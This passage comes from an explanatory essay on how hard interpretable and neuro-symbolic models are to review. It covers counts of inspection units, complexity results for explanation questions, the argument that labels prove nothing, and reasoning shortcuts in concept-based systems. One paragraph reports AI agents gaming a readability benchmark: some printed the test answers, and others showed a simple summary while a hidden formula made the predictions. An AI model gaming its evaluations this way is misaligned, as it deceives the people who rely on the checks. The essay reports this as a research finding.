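It isn't clear how much of the reduction comes from using each variable in only one tree, because the experiments never lift that restriction on its own. They do test removing the joint fit, which raises the mean load from 72 to 120 and lowers AUC to 0.809.

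The table's figure of 12,593 units for the additive model is a poor guide to the work of reviewing it. Researchers usually class explainable boosting machines as interpretable, yet on breast cancer data with 30 features this one has more than eight times the load of XGBoost. The load is high because the software stores each curve as a long series of small steps, and each step adds to the count. But a doctor would look at graphs of the curves, and can take in a smoothly rising curve with 400 steps about as fast as one with 40. For a single prediction, the additive model has the lowest load of all.

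### What the smaller model gives up

The loss in accuracy is small but real. XGBoost had the higher AUC on eleven of the twelve datasets and tied on the twelfth. The additive model was ahead by 0.023 on average. Both differences were statistically significant, but the differences from RuleFit, random forests and a third tree method were not.

The restriction on variables also limits what the model can express. Suppose age changes the effect of smoking and, separately, the effect of cholesterol. The model can capture both relationships only if all three variables go into the same tree, which must then be larger. However, a tree can combine three or more variables, whereas the additive model's software automatically detects only pairs.

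The separation is also less complete than the phrase "non-overlapping rule contributions" in the paper's abstract suggests, because direct terms in the default version may share variables with each other. The paper is inconsistent about whether they may also share variables with the trees. A proof assumes that they don't, but the description of the experiments allows it. A strict version forbids all sharing, which cuts the number of active direct terms by 89 per cent and lowers AUC by another 1.8 points.

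The rules also need to be read again after a model is retrained. The most common combination of three or more variables appeared in only 4 of 15 training runs on the heart disease data. Different runs often used different conditions to select nearly the same patients. A hospital that retrains its model each year may therefore get similar predictions from rules that its reviewers have never seen.

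### Whether the count predicts good reviewing

Nobody reviewed any of these models. Krishnamoorthy acknowledges that the measures don't capture how hard a condition is to understand, and asks for studies with domain experts.

One condition in the method's heart disease model is that trestbps × thal exceeds 290. This multiplies a patient's resting blood pressure by a number that stands for a category of scan result. It counts as one condition, the same as "age over 60", but a cardiologist has no obvious way to judge whether 290 is sensible. Leaving out such combinations lowers the load per prediction from 30 to about 19, but also lowers AUC by 1.1 points. A reviewer may find that trade-off worthwhile, but the whole-model load hardly reflects it, falling only from 72 to 62.

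Counts are even less reliable for comparing different kinds of model. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, compared 12 ways of replacing a forest of 500 trees with a smaller model. They counted splits in trees, conditions in rules and coefficients in linear models. One method, GUIDE, often scored zero because it made no splits, although its model contained a regression equation for the whole dataset. Mairhöfer and colleagues accept that such scores aren't comparable. They also found that some replacements matched the forest's predictions while using different variables, which is the problem Rudin describes with imitations.

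Which of two models ranks as easier to read can depend on the measure. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) took small models that control simulated vehicles, robots and games, and rewrote each as plain Python with every calculation spelled out. They used the program's running time as a proxy for the effort of tracing one decision, and its file size as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole model. Trees did better than small neural networks on running time, but a network could do better on file size than a tree with a similar number of parameters. An auditor handling a patient's appeal therefore has to count what must be read for one prediction, while an auditor searching for any rule that breaks the law has to count the whole model.

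*Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested a reader instead of counting how much there was to read. It gave a language model, usually GPT-4o, the printed text of a fitted model and asked questions with known answers, such as what the fitted model predicts for a given input. The language model did badly with methods whose printouts grow with the data, including the explainable boosting machine. This supports the idea that length makes a model harder to read, at least for an AI reader that gets text and no graphs.

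Singh and colleagues also had AI agents design new models to do well on such a score. Some of the models printed the answers to the test questions, and others printed a straight-line summary while a more complicated formula made the predictions. A vendor who had to meet a limit on inspection units would have a similar incentive to make the printout short.

There is little evidence from people. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, counted the operations needed for one prediction and analysed the answers of 930 people who worked through models by hand. People took longer when there were more operations, but their accuracy fell clearly only for decision trees. Slack and colleagues also cite experiments with 900 people in which more complex rule sets slowed readers but did not significantly affect accuracy. So a count seems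 to predict a reader's speed better than their accuracy. Participants in Slack and colleagues' study dealt with one prediction at a time, so it did not test the whole-model measure.

A direct test would take fairly little work, because suitable models already exist. Krishnamoorthy built five variants of the method for the breast cancer data. Their AUCs all lie between 0.983 and 0.988, but their whole-model loads range from 43 to 232. Researchers could plant the same faults in each, such as a reversed inequality, and give pathologists an hour to find them. Other pathologists would look for the faults by running the model without reading it. If the gain from reading shrinks as the load grows, and the same relationship holds for models from other datasets, the load would be a useful substitute for a test with people.

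The pathologists should also have to explain what the model does. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 23 participants predicted at least 80 per cent of an AI's decisions correctly, but only 12 of them could state its rule. The test should also include a RuleFit model, which needs 63 inspection units on the same data. If reviewers do much worse with its 63 overlapping conditions than with 184 conditions in separate trees, designers should focus less on the number of conditions and more on how they interact.

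## Which questions about a readable model are hard to answer

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's seven-line rule list has only 12 conditions, yet a careful reader can still give the wrong reason for its output. Answering a question about a model can take a reviewer far more work than reading the model. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proposed measuring this work by how hard the question is for a computer. For a given question, one type of model ranks as more interpretable than another if the question falls into a strictly easier class of problems for that type. Later papers call this computational interpretability.

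A type of model that makes one question easy to answer can make another hard. Barceló and colleagues imagine a journal that uses a model to accept or reject papers. A rejected author might learn that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough, that the model rejects any paper over 10 pages in type smaller than 11 point, or that it accepts only one in 20 papers that cite nothing from the journal. Each of these explanations answers a different question about the same model.

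### What counts as hard

A problem is easy, in this sense, if a program can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. If the steps grow with the square, doubling the size of the model quadruples them. For the hard problems below, the number of steps can grow exponentially with every known method, for example by doubling with each yes-or-no input added to the model.

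A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. A completed sudoku, for example, is quick to check even if it was slow to find. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has such evidence. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. The class #P consists of counting problems, which ask how many solutions there are. Σ₂ᵖ consists of problems in which even checking a proposed solution may be as hard as a coNP problem. All the hardness results here assume that these classes differ from polynomial time and from each other, as researchers widely believe.

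### Five questions about a very small tree

For example, the driving rule can be written as a decision tree. x1 stands for "red light" and x2 for "pedestrian", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The tree tests x1 first. If x1 is 1, the car stops. If x1 is 0, the tree tests x2, and the car stops if x2 is 1 and proceeds if it is 0. At the crossing with the green light and the pram, x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, so the output is "stop".

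- Check a sufficient reason: if certain inputs keep their present values, is the output guaranteed whatever the others are? Fixing x2 = 1 guarantees a stop. Fixing x1 = 0 doesn't, because the car proceeds if there is no pedestrian.
- Find the smallest sufficient reason: is there one with at most k inputs? Here x2 = 1 is enough by itself, so the answer is yes for k = 1.
- Find the smallest change: can changing at most k inputs flip the output? Removing the pedestrian does so, and that is one change.
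- Count completions: if certain inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the others give "stop"? With x1 = 0 there are two ways to fill in x2, and one of them gives a stop.
- Compute Shapley values: how much of the output should each input get credit for?

The Shapley value needs a formula. Let v(S) be the expected output when the inputs in the set S have their present values and the others are random. The credit for an input i is then

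average, over all orders of revealing the inputs, of v(inputs before i, plus i) − v(inputs before i)

Suppose 0 and 1 are equally likely for each input, and a stop counts as 1. Before either input is known, v is 3/4, because three of the four combinations give a stop. It is 1/2 when only x1 = 0 is known, and 1 whenever x2 = 1 is known. If x1 is revealed first, it contributes −1/4 and x2 then contributes +1/2. If x2 is revealed first, it contributes +1/4 and x1 then contributes 0. The averages are −1/8 for the green light (x1) and +3/8 for the pedestrian (x2). They add up to 1/4, the difference between the actual output of 1 and the expected 3/4.

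Most of these questions are about why the model gave a particular output, or what change in the input would alter it. The first is also a way to ask whether the rules ever break a requirement. For example, "Does the car always stop when the symbol 'pedestrian' is true?" means the same as "Is x2 = 1 a sufficient reason to stop?" None of the five is about what would happen if an engineer edited the rules.

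### Conditions on a route that make no difference

The tree's path for the crossing has two conditions, "no red light" and "pedestrian". Only the second is needed to explain the stop, since the car would also have stopped at a red light. A log that prints the whole path still lists the absence of a red light as part of the reason for stopping.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that this redundancy gets worse with more inputs. Take the rule "x1 or x2 or … or xm". If the first input a tree tests is 1, the rule is true. If it is 0, the tree has to apply the same rule to the remaining inputs. The tree therefore always has a path on which the first m − 1 inputs tested are 0 and the last is 1. That path lists m conditions, although the last one is sufficient. This happens whatever the order of the tests, even in the smallest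 possible tree.

Routes through ordinary trees also contain unnecessary conditions. Izza and colleagues looked at trees from two learning programs and found that, on average, 32.1 per cent of routes had at least one such condition with one program and 46.9 per cent with the other. All 24 example trees they list from textbooks and research papers also had such routes. One tree for judging tic-tac-toe positions, produced by software designed to find the smallest accurate tree, has a route that tests five squares when two are enough to determine the answer. A much deeper tree for thyroid data has a route with 40 tests, although five or six inputs are enough.

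Software can easily remove the surplus inputs. It starts with all the inputs on the route and lets each one vary in turn. If the tree could then reach a different answer, the software keeps that input fixed; otherwise it drops the input and leaves it free to vary. After one pass the reason is irreducible, meaning that no remaining input can be dropped. For one of the two learning programs, this took 0.06 seconds per tree on average, compared with 70 seconds to train the tree.

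The program may not find the smallest irreducible reason, though, because its result can depend on the order in which it tries the inputs. Finding the smallest is NP-complete even for a single tree. In practice the difference may not matter much to a reader. In Izza and colleagues' experiments, one route with ten tests has 39 irreducible reasons, with between two and four inputs each and 3.8 on average. A program that stops at the first reason will probably return four inputs when two would be enough.

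### What happens when models vote

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares single models with ensembles, which combine the votes of several models, sometimes with weights. A linear model here adds up weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. A question is "easy" if it can be answered in polynomial time.

| Question | One tree | A small fixed number of trees | Any number of trees or linear models | One linear model | Linear models that suffice for hardness |
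|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete | Easy | 2 |
| Smallest change | Easy | Easy | NP-complete | Easy | 2 |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Easy | 5 |
| Count completions | Easy | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete | 1 |
| Shapley values | Easy | Easy | #P-hard | #P-complete | 1 |

Four of the five questions are easy for a single decision tree because its routes are all written out and never overlap. A program can check a sufficient reason by going through the routes that end in a different answer and confirming that the fixed inputs block each one. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder because the program has to choose the fewest inputs that block all those routes, and the number of possible choices grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

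For a single linear model, by contrast, the smallest sufficient reason is easy to find, because a program can rank the inputs by how far each could move the total, and counting completions is hard. So neither type is simply more interpretable than the other, as Barceló and colleagues concluded. They also found that both rank above neural networks on most of the questions, in line with common opinion.

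#### Why many small trees are hard

Suppose a hospital has ten alarm rules with three conditions each, such as "over 60, smokes, has a fever". It turns each rule into a small tree that votes yes when the rule applies, and adds nine trees that always vote yes. A majority of the 19 votes is ten, so the ensemble raises the alarm exactly when at least one rule applies.

Checking whether the ensemble raises the alarm for every possible patient means searching for a patient for whom all ten rules fail. Each rule can fail in three ways, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations to consider, many of them contradictory. With 100 rules there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Clever methods skip most of the combinations, but this is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem, and no known method is fast in every case. The problem is hard even though every tree in the ensemble is tiny,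 so making the individual models smaller doesn't remove the hardness, as Bassan and colleagues point out.

#### Why two linear models are enough

Suppose two models use the same weights for a set of yes-or-no inputs, and each adds up the weights of the inputs that are switched on. The first outputs yes if the total is at least a target number T, and the second outputs yes if it is at most T. Each model is trivial to analyse separately. When two models are combined by majority vote, both must output yes, so this pair outputs yes only if the total is exactly T.

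Checking whether the pair can ever output yes then means checking whether some of these numbers add up to exactly T, which is the subset-sum problem. With weights of 14, 23, 31 and 47 and a target of 61, the solution 14 + 47 is easy to find. In general, where there may be hundreds of very long numbers, the problem is NP-complete. This argument depends on the numbers being long. If two clinical scores award between one and ten points per symptom, a program can tabulate every pair of totals a patient could have. The result for two linear models is therefore less alarming for points-based scores than for models with finely tuned weights.

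#### Why a few trees stay manageable

A few trees can be merged into one. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) attach a copy of the second tree to every end point of the first, then a copy of the third to every end point of the result, and so on. Each end point of the merged tree gets the majority vote of the trees along its route. If k trees have at most m end points each, the merged tree has at most mᵏ.

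Three trees with 16 end points each give at most 4,096 combinations, which a computer can easily handle. Ten give about a trillion. The 200-tree XGBoost model from the previous section would give 16²⁰⁰, a number with 241 digits. So "a small fixed number" has to be very small. Bassan and colleagues' proofs imply that no method can completely avoid this kind of growth.

They advise practitioners who care about explanations to prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones. That is good advice for someone who will use software to answer the questions, but perhaps not for someone who has to read a deep tree.

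Krishnamoorthy's rule that each variable may appear in only one tree also makes sufficient reasons easy to check, even with many trees, provided each tree is easy to analyse by itself. A program can find the lowest score each tree can reach while certain inputs stay fixed. Because the trees share no variables, the sum of these minimums is the lowest total the whole model can reach. In the default version, where some terms do share variables, the sum is still a lower bound, so the program would never approve a false reason but might reject a true one.

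### Rule lists and rule sets

These questions are harder to answer for rules than for trees, although rules look simpler. Ordyniak and colleagues show that even finding an irreducible sufficient reason is coNP-hard for a single rule list or rule set, including when every rule is short. The same task is easy for a tree.

In the alarm example, the rule set states when the alarm goes off, and every other patient gets the default answer. The rules don't describe what those other patients have in common. A tree does describe them, with a separate route for each kind of patient who gets no alarm, but it is often much larger than the rule set.

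There are two exceptions. All the questions that Ordyniak and colleagues study become manageable when there are few rules, even if each rule is long. Finding the smallest change that alters the answer is also manageable when the rules are short and only a few inputs need to change. For a rule list, their program takes each rule with a different answer in turn and changes whatever inputs are needed to make that rule apply. If an earlier rule still applies, the program tries each change that would stop it from applying. With at most a conditions per rule and at most k changes, the program tries at most aᵏ possibilities for each target rule, which is nine for three conditions and two changes.

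An applicant may therefore be able to find out quickly from a rule list what to change, even when the smallest sufficient reason for the decision is too hard to compute. Ordyniak and colleagues say that practitioners can use such results to consider how much computation explanations require when choosing between interpretable models.

### Additive models and the kind of input

In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) studied models that add up one curve per input, the same family as the explainable boosting machine. They found that the difficulty of answering a question about these models depends on what values the inputs can take, which isn't the case for trees or neural networks. It also depends on whether each curve is a spline (a smooth curve made of joined polynomials), a small neural network or a set of boosted trees.

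| Inputs | Curves | Sufficient reasons and smallest change | Does an input ever matter? | Shapley values, numerical output | Shapley values, yes-or-no output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short list of values | Any | Easy | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| Discrete values over a wide range | Splines | Easy | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| Discrete values over a wide range | Networks or boosted trees | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |
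| Continuous | Splines | Easy | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Continuous | Networks or boosted trees | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |

In the easy cases, finding a sufficient reason depends on finding the highest and lowest points of each curve. Suppose a patient's score is 5 and the model flags anyone at 0 or above. Changing the age could lower the score by at most 6, changing the blood pressure by at most 3, and changing the temperature by at most 1. If the age stays fixed, the other two can lower the score by only 4, to 1, so the age is a sufficient reason by itself. Changing the age is also the smallest change that could reverse the decision, because a different age could bring the score down to −1.

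If an input has only a few possible values, a program can try them all, and it can find the extremes of a spline by calculus. But the highest point of a network with a single numerical input can be anywhere in an enormous range, and finding it is hard in the worst case.

Unlike the other questions, whether an input ever matters is easier to answer for continuous inputs than for discrete ones. A spline on a continuous input is irrelevant only if it contributes nothing anywhere, which is simple to check. With discrete inputs, a curve may contribute a little but never enough to move any possible total across the threshold. To rule that out, a program has to consider the totals that the other inputs can produce, much as in the subset-sum problem.

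These results suggest fairly easy remedies. Designers can group a continuous measurement into a few ranges, as many programs for additive models already do. When inputs have few possible values, designers can also round the coefficients, which makes counting completions and computing Shapley values manageable for yes-or-no outputs. Bassan and colleagues do not establish what happens when the model includes curves for pairs of inputs, as explainable boosting machines often do.

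An explainable boosting machine with grouped inputs and no such pairs is one of the easier models for a computer to answer questions about. In Krishnamoorthy's count it had the heaviest whole-model load, so the two measures give it nearly opposite rankings.

### What the ranking implies for reviewers

The proofs concern the worst case as models grow without limit, and Barceló and colleagues name the focus on worst cases as a limitation of their work. Structural components in real hybrids are often small enough to check by brute force. The BDD-OIA driving task, for example, has 21 yes-or-no concepts, which makes 2,097,152 combinations, and an ordinary laptop can run a set of rules on all of them. For larger models, researchers translate the question into a logical formula or an integer program and pass it to a general-purpose solver. Bassan and colleagues list several tools that do this for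 tree ensembles. You can't tell from a hardness proof how long a solver will take on a particular hospital's model, so the hospital has to run the solver to find out.

"Easy" is also relative to the size of the model. All five questions, including the smallest sufficient reason, are easy for a lookup table that lists every possible combination of inputs with its output, because the number of steps grows only as a modest power of the number of rows. By this measure, the table is more interpretable than a decision tree. But a table for 20 yes-or-no inputs would need over a million rows, too many for anyone to read. Computational interpretability is therefore useful as a measure of readability only with a limit on model size.

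There is some direct evidence that the ranking doesn't match people's performance. Ordyniak and colleagues found that rule lists and rule sets fall in the same classes of difficulty, but people in Lakkaraju and colleagues' study described classes far more accurately from a set of independent rules than from a rule list. Barceló and colleagues wanted to see whether a formal notion would agree with common opinion about which models are interpretable, and it mostly did. They don't claim that their measure captures human understanding.

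When a hardness result shows that a question is hard for every program, no training course or diagram will give reviewers a quick method that always works. A reviewer who answers such a question by reading a large ensemble either happened to get an easy model or overlooked cases. Questions that are easy for a computer can still be hard for a person, who can't check 4,096 routes in an instant as a computer can.

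So for many questions the realistic reviewer is a person with a solver, and what matters is whether the solver's answer is any use to that person. Izza and colleagues give an example from a tree that predicts reoffending, for someone aged 25 with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes. A program can report any of these reasons for the prediction:

- The person is 25 and has two prior offences.
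- The person is 25 or younger and has two or three prior offences.
- The person is 25 or younger and has at least two prior offences.

All three reasons are correct, and none includes the juvenile record, which the tree tests but makes no difference here. A defence lawyer can learn very little about anyone else from the first. The second uses the ranges on the tree's own route and is the kind Izza and colleagues compute. The third is the most informative, but they leave finding such reasons to future work.

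A correct reason can also mislead by what it omits. A program may have many reasons to choose from, as with the route that had 39 irreducible ones. If one reason for refusing a loan includes the applicant's sex and another doesn't, a lender could show the regulator the second. That reason would be true and sufficient, but it wouldn't show that the model ignores sex. The regulator should instead ask whether changing only the recorded sex ever changes the decision. A program can check this easily for a single tree.

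Sufficient reasons also have to hold for every combination of values, including impossible ones such as a three-year-old with 20 years of employment. As a result, a reason can include conditions that are unnecessary for any real person. Izza and colleagues' method can exclude impossible combinations if someone writes them down as simple rules, but the reviewer then has to check those rules too.

In a hybrid system, all of this applies to the symbols. A program can prove in a fraction of a second that "pedestrian" is a sufficient reason for the car to stop. Explaining why the network output "pedestrian" would require finding the smallest set of pixels sufficient for that output. For neural networks in general, that problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and even checking whether a proposed set is sufficient is coNP-complete.

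## Whether symbols mean what their names say

The proof that "pedestrian" is a sufficient reason to stop does not depend on what makes that symbol true. Researchers call the link between a symbol and what it is supposed to stand for its grounding. If the grounding is wrong, a reader can follow every rule correctly and still misunderstand the system, and a familiar name makes this mistake easy to make.

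### The argument that labels prove nothing

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that models built from logic, probability or causal graphs are no easier to interpret than neural networks. His example is a small causal graph like those in Judea Pearl's work. The season affects how likely it is to rain and how likely someone is to run a sprinkler. Rain or the sprinkler can make the pavement wet, which makes it slippery.

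Wentworth's first premise is that the mathematics ignores the labels. Write a for the season, b for the sprinkler, c for rain, d for a wet pavement and e for a slippery one. The graph then amounts to

P(a, b, c, d, e) = P(a) × P(b | a) × P(c | a) × P(d | b, c) × P(e | d)

where P(b | a) is the probability of b given a. A program needs only this formula and a table of numbers for each factor. The same graph could describe someone's sleep, with the season affecting room temperature and exercise, both of those affecting sleep quality, and sleep quality affecting the next day's productivity. If someone replaced all five names with random strings, the program would calculate exactly as before.

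Wentworth's next premise is that interpreting a model means matching its parts to things in the world. For example, researchers have interpreted a neuron if they find that it responds reliably to trees. On this view, a node labelled "tree" needs the same checking as an unlabelled neuron, because the label is no evidence that the node responds to trees. Wentworth thinks labels can even do harm, because a reader who sees "sprinkler" on a node believes they know what it represents, a mistake nobody makes about an unlabelled neuron.

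Drew McDermott made much the same complaint about AI programs in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). He objected to researchers calling the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND", because the name assumes that the program understands and may mislead the programmer most of all. He advised calling the loop "G0034" and then seeing whether anyone could be persuaded that G0034 does some part of understanding. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces the passage from a later paper by Melanie Mitchell, who lists such names among the common fallacies about AI.

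### What the structure still contributes

The premise about mathematics is true, but the one about interpretation is too narrow for an auditor. Someone can work out the output of the fever-and-cough program after all its variable names are removed, and a solver can check whether the driving rule contradicts another rule without a definition of "pedestrian". The argument shows that a label isn't evidence of meaning, but an auditor can still use the structure to answer questions that are only about the symbols.

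Several people objected in the comments on Wentworth's post. One argued that the learning, rather than the networks, makes deep learning hard to interpret. People could read a neural network too if engineers chose a meaning for every neuron in advance and set the weights to match. Pearl's graph is readable because a person drew it. Another commenter distinguished between parts that people optimise for a job they have defined and parts that training adjusts together to improve the final result. Someone accepted in reply that this makes some models more interpretable than others, but argued that most of the work is still in finding out what the internal parts correspond to. The commenter agreed that the difference is mostly one of degree if the probabilistic model is itself learned.

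Size matters as well. Suppose a problem takes 5,000 unlabelled parameters with deep learning and five with a probabilistic program. As one commenter points out, the five are obviously easier to interpret, so the title of Wentworth's post is too strong. If the numbers are a quadrillion and a trillion, nobody can interpret either model, and it hardly matters which is worse. (Whether a general-purpose system would have to be that large is a separate dispute.)

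The objection that Wentworth's side of the thread came closest to accepting is that knowing how a system calculates is valuable even if its parts can't be interpreted. If researchers discovered that a neural network was performing Bayesian inference on an enormous graph, they would have made a lot of progress, even if they couldn't interpret a single node. Anyone who builds the graph directly knows from the start that the system works this way.

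A label also makes checking easier by suggesting what to test, but someone still has to do the checking. For a node called "pedestrian", a tester can compare its outputs on photographs with and without pedestrians. For neuron G0034, the tester first has to guess what it might respond to.

In many hybrid systems, an engineer chooses a symbol's name, such as "pedestrian" in a driving rule, but training determines which images activate the symbol. Marconato and colleagues note that people are likely to assume the symbol means what its name says, because in an ordinary logic program it does.

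### How training can attach the wrong meaning

Marconato and colleagues divide a hybrid of this kind into two functions. The concept extractor f is a network that turns an image x into concept values c. The inference layer β applies the rules to c to produce the answer y. Training uses images labelled with the correct answers and adjusts f until β(f(x)) matches those answers. The training data usually doesn't include the true concepts g, which describe what is actually in the scene.

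To see what can go wrong, ignore the pixels and describe the network by a mapping α from the true concepts to the reported ones. (Formally, α(g) is the average of f over all images whose true concepts are g.) The intended mapping reports the truth, so α(g) = g. A reasoning shortcut is any other mapping that the network could learn for which

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the training data

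The system then gets every training answer right, although its mapping from true to reported concepts is wrong somewhere.

For the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", the possibilities are easy to list.

| In the scene | Right answer | What the network may report without an error in the answer | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither | 1 |
| Red light only | Stop | Red light, pedestrian or both | 3 |
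| Pedestrian only | Stop | Red light, pedestrian or both | 3 |
| Both | Stop | Red light, pedestrian or both | 3 |

If all four combinations occur in training, 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 deterministic mappings keep every answer right. Only one of them is correct, so the other 26 are shortcuts. In general, M combinations of concepts that lead to the same answer multiply the number of mappings by Mᴹ. Suppose there is a third concept, "green light", and the car may go only if the light is green and there is neither a red light nor a pedestrian. One combination then means "go" and seven mean "stop", so 7⁷ = 823,543 mappings give the right answer every time.

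More training data of the same kind can't rule out any of the 27 mappings, because they all give the right answer on every possible image. Marconato and colleagues present a proof that this ambiguity remains even with unlimited data whenever several combinations lead to the same answer and the network is flexible enough. Missing data makes the problem worse. If no training image shows a pedestrian without a red light, the network may report any of the four combinations for that scene, and the number of mappings rises to 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36. In nine of them, the network reports neither a pedestrian nor a red light for that scene, so the car drives at the pedestrian.

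Now suppose that each reported concept may depend only on its own true concept. The scene with neither a pedestrian nor a red light then requires each symbol to be off whenever its own concept is absent. In a scene with only a pedestrian, "red light" must therefore be off, so "pedestrian" must be on for the car to stop. The same reasoning applies to a scene with only a red light, so only the correct mapping remains. But this restriction works only if engineers can tell the network which part of the image belongs to which name, for example by cropping the image to the traffic light. If each symbol may depend on either one of the true concepts, the mapping that swaps pedestrians and red lights also remains possible.

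The network and the rule layer must use numbers, as well as names, in the same sense. Marra and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs 0.7 and 0.2 for two events. Multiplying these numbers gives the probability that both events happen only if the events are independent. If they aren't, a rule layer that multiplies the numbers will calculate the wrong probability even when both estimates are good.

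### A second rule exposes the fault

In the earlier example, a woman with a pram crosses while the light for cars is green. Suppose the network has learned to turn on "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians, and never turns on "pedestrian". The car correctly stops, but the logged reason is false: "pedestrian no, red light yes, stop rule applied".

An ambulance maker then reuses the network and adds the emergency exception, which lets the vehicle proceed if no pedestrian is on the street. When the ambulance reaches the same crossing with its siren on, "pedestrian" is false, so the new rule applies and the ambulance drives at the woman. Both rules are sensible, and a reviewer who checks the logic of the trace will find no error.

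Another shortcut is to swap the pedestrian and red-light concepts. In an emergency, a network that did this would also drive at the pedestrian, and it would stop at a red light when the crossing was empty. All 27 mappings get a perfect score under the original rule, but only 12 report a pedestrian whenever there is one. The other 15 would drive the ambulance at a pedestrian in at least one kind of scene.

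Marconato and colleagues point out that shortcuts do no harm if the only goal is accurate answers under the original rules and conditions. In one experiment they describe, an agent has to fetch a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before going to a door. The agent can confuse the two objects and still learn the task. The confusion matters only if someone gives the agent another task with the same objects, or reads its record to find out what it picked up first.

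### What a formal proof proves

Before anyone can prove that the vehicle always stops for a pedestrian, somebody has to define "pedestrian" for the prover, and a logical formula for how a pedestrian looks in an image is beyond anyone. In neuro-symbolic verification, a trained concept extractor supplies the definition. Engineers translate it into logic along with the system under test, so the property becomes:

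for every image x, if f reports a pedestrian in x, the vehicle stops

The ambulance satisfies this property because its extractor never reports a pedestrian, so the condition is never met and there is no counterexample. The prover returns a valid proof even though the vehicle runs people over in emergencies. Using a different extractor for the definition helps only if that extractor is better grounded.

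The proof is still useful because it rules out errors in the rules. To apply it to real pedestrians on roads, an auditor also needs to know how often the extractor misses one. The auditor can't calculate that rate from the symbols. Someone has to measure it on images whose contents are known, and it holds only for conditions similar to those in the images.

### How often trained systems learn shortcuts

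A count of possible shortcuts doesn't show how often training ends in one. Marconato and colleagues say that the frequency is hard to gauge in real applications, though researchers have found shortcuts in many benchmarks. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025), Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues measured answers and concepts separately on three tasks. In one, the system adds two handwritten digits. In another, it outputs only whether the sum is odd or even. In the third, Clevr, a logical formula sorts computer-generated scenes of two to four objects into three classes.

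The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a system's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects. DeepProbLog has the correct rule built in, while the other system learns its rule from the data along with the concepts.

| Task | System | Answers | Concepts | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | Rule given | 0.98 | 0.99 | – |
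| Sum of two digits | Rule learned | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Odd or even sum | Rule given | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |
| Odd or even sum | Rule learned | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Clevr | Rule given | 0.99 | 0.25 | – |
| Clevr | Rule learned | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

Addition provably has no shortcuts when the same network reads each digit separately, and in that setting the network learned the right concepts. In the odd-or-even task, however, a network can report 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one and still get every answer right. Swapped names alone don't explain the low concept scores, because Bortolotti and colleagues matched the learned concepts to the true ones as well as they could before scoring them.

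*Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (Xu, 2026) reports much less alarming results. Xu trained standard systems on digit arithmetic, with ten training runs per task, and found 94 cases in 40,000 evaluations where the answer was right but the digits were wrong. All 94 occurred where a product was zero, because if one digit is 0, misreading the other doesn't change the product. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 behaved as zero had, all the errors involved 7 instead. Twelve other answers were also ambiguous according to the theory, but none of them produced an error.

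Ordinary misreadings account for many of the 94. Xu estimates that if a network misread each digit independently at its usual rate, about 6.2 per run would leave the answer right by chance, compared with the 9.4 observed. So the frequency of shortcuts depends heavily on how much can be inferred about the concepts from the answers. That is usually a lot when the answer is the full result of a sum or product, but very little when it is only "odd or even", and "stop or go" is closer to "odd or even".

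### When the system learns the rules as well

The systems that learned their own rules did worse in the table because they can go wrong in more ways. Bortolotti and colleagues call a wrong combination of concepts and rules a joint reasoning shortcut. For the odd-or-even task with digits from 0 to 4, they count 64 ordinary shortcuts and about 100,000 joint ones.

They also tested a training set that contained pairs of two odd digits, two even digits, and an odd digit followed by an even one, but never an even digit followed by an odd one. A system can get all of these pairs right by reporting 1 for odd and 0 for even, then subtracting the second number from the first. This gives 0 for two odd or two even digits and 1 for odd followed by even. For the missing kind of pair, it gives 0 − 1 = −1, which is wrong.

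The trained systems failed in much the same way. Without extra labels, a concept bottleneck model (a network whose predictions pass through a layer of concepts) scored 0.99 on the familiar kinds of pair and 0.01 on the missing kind. Training the rule layer on true digits with their answers left the score on the missing kind at 0.01. Labelling every digit instead raised it to 0.40, and doing both raised it to 0.97. Even then, the learned rule scored only 0.69 when Bortolotti and colleagues tested it on the true digits of the missing pairs.

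A learned rule is therefore harder to review than one written by a person. A reviewer who reads "first minus second" may well conclude that the rule is wrong, even though it is right for all the data the system has seen. Correcting the rule to "first plus second is odd" fixes the system only if the concepts actually mean odd and even.

### Looking for shortcuts before training

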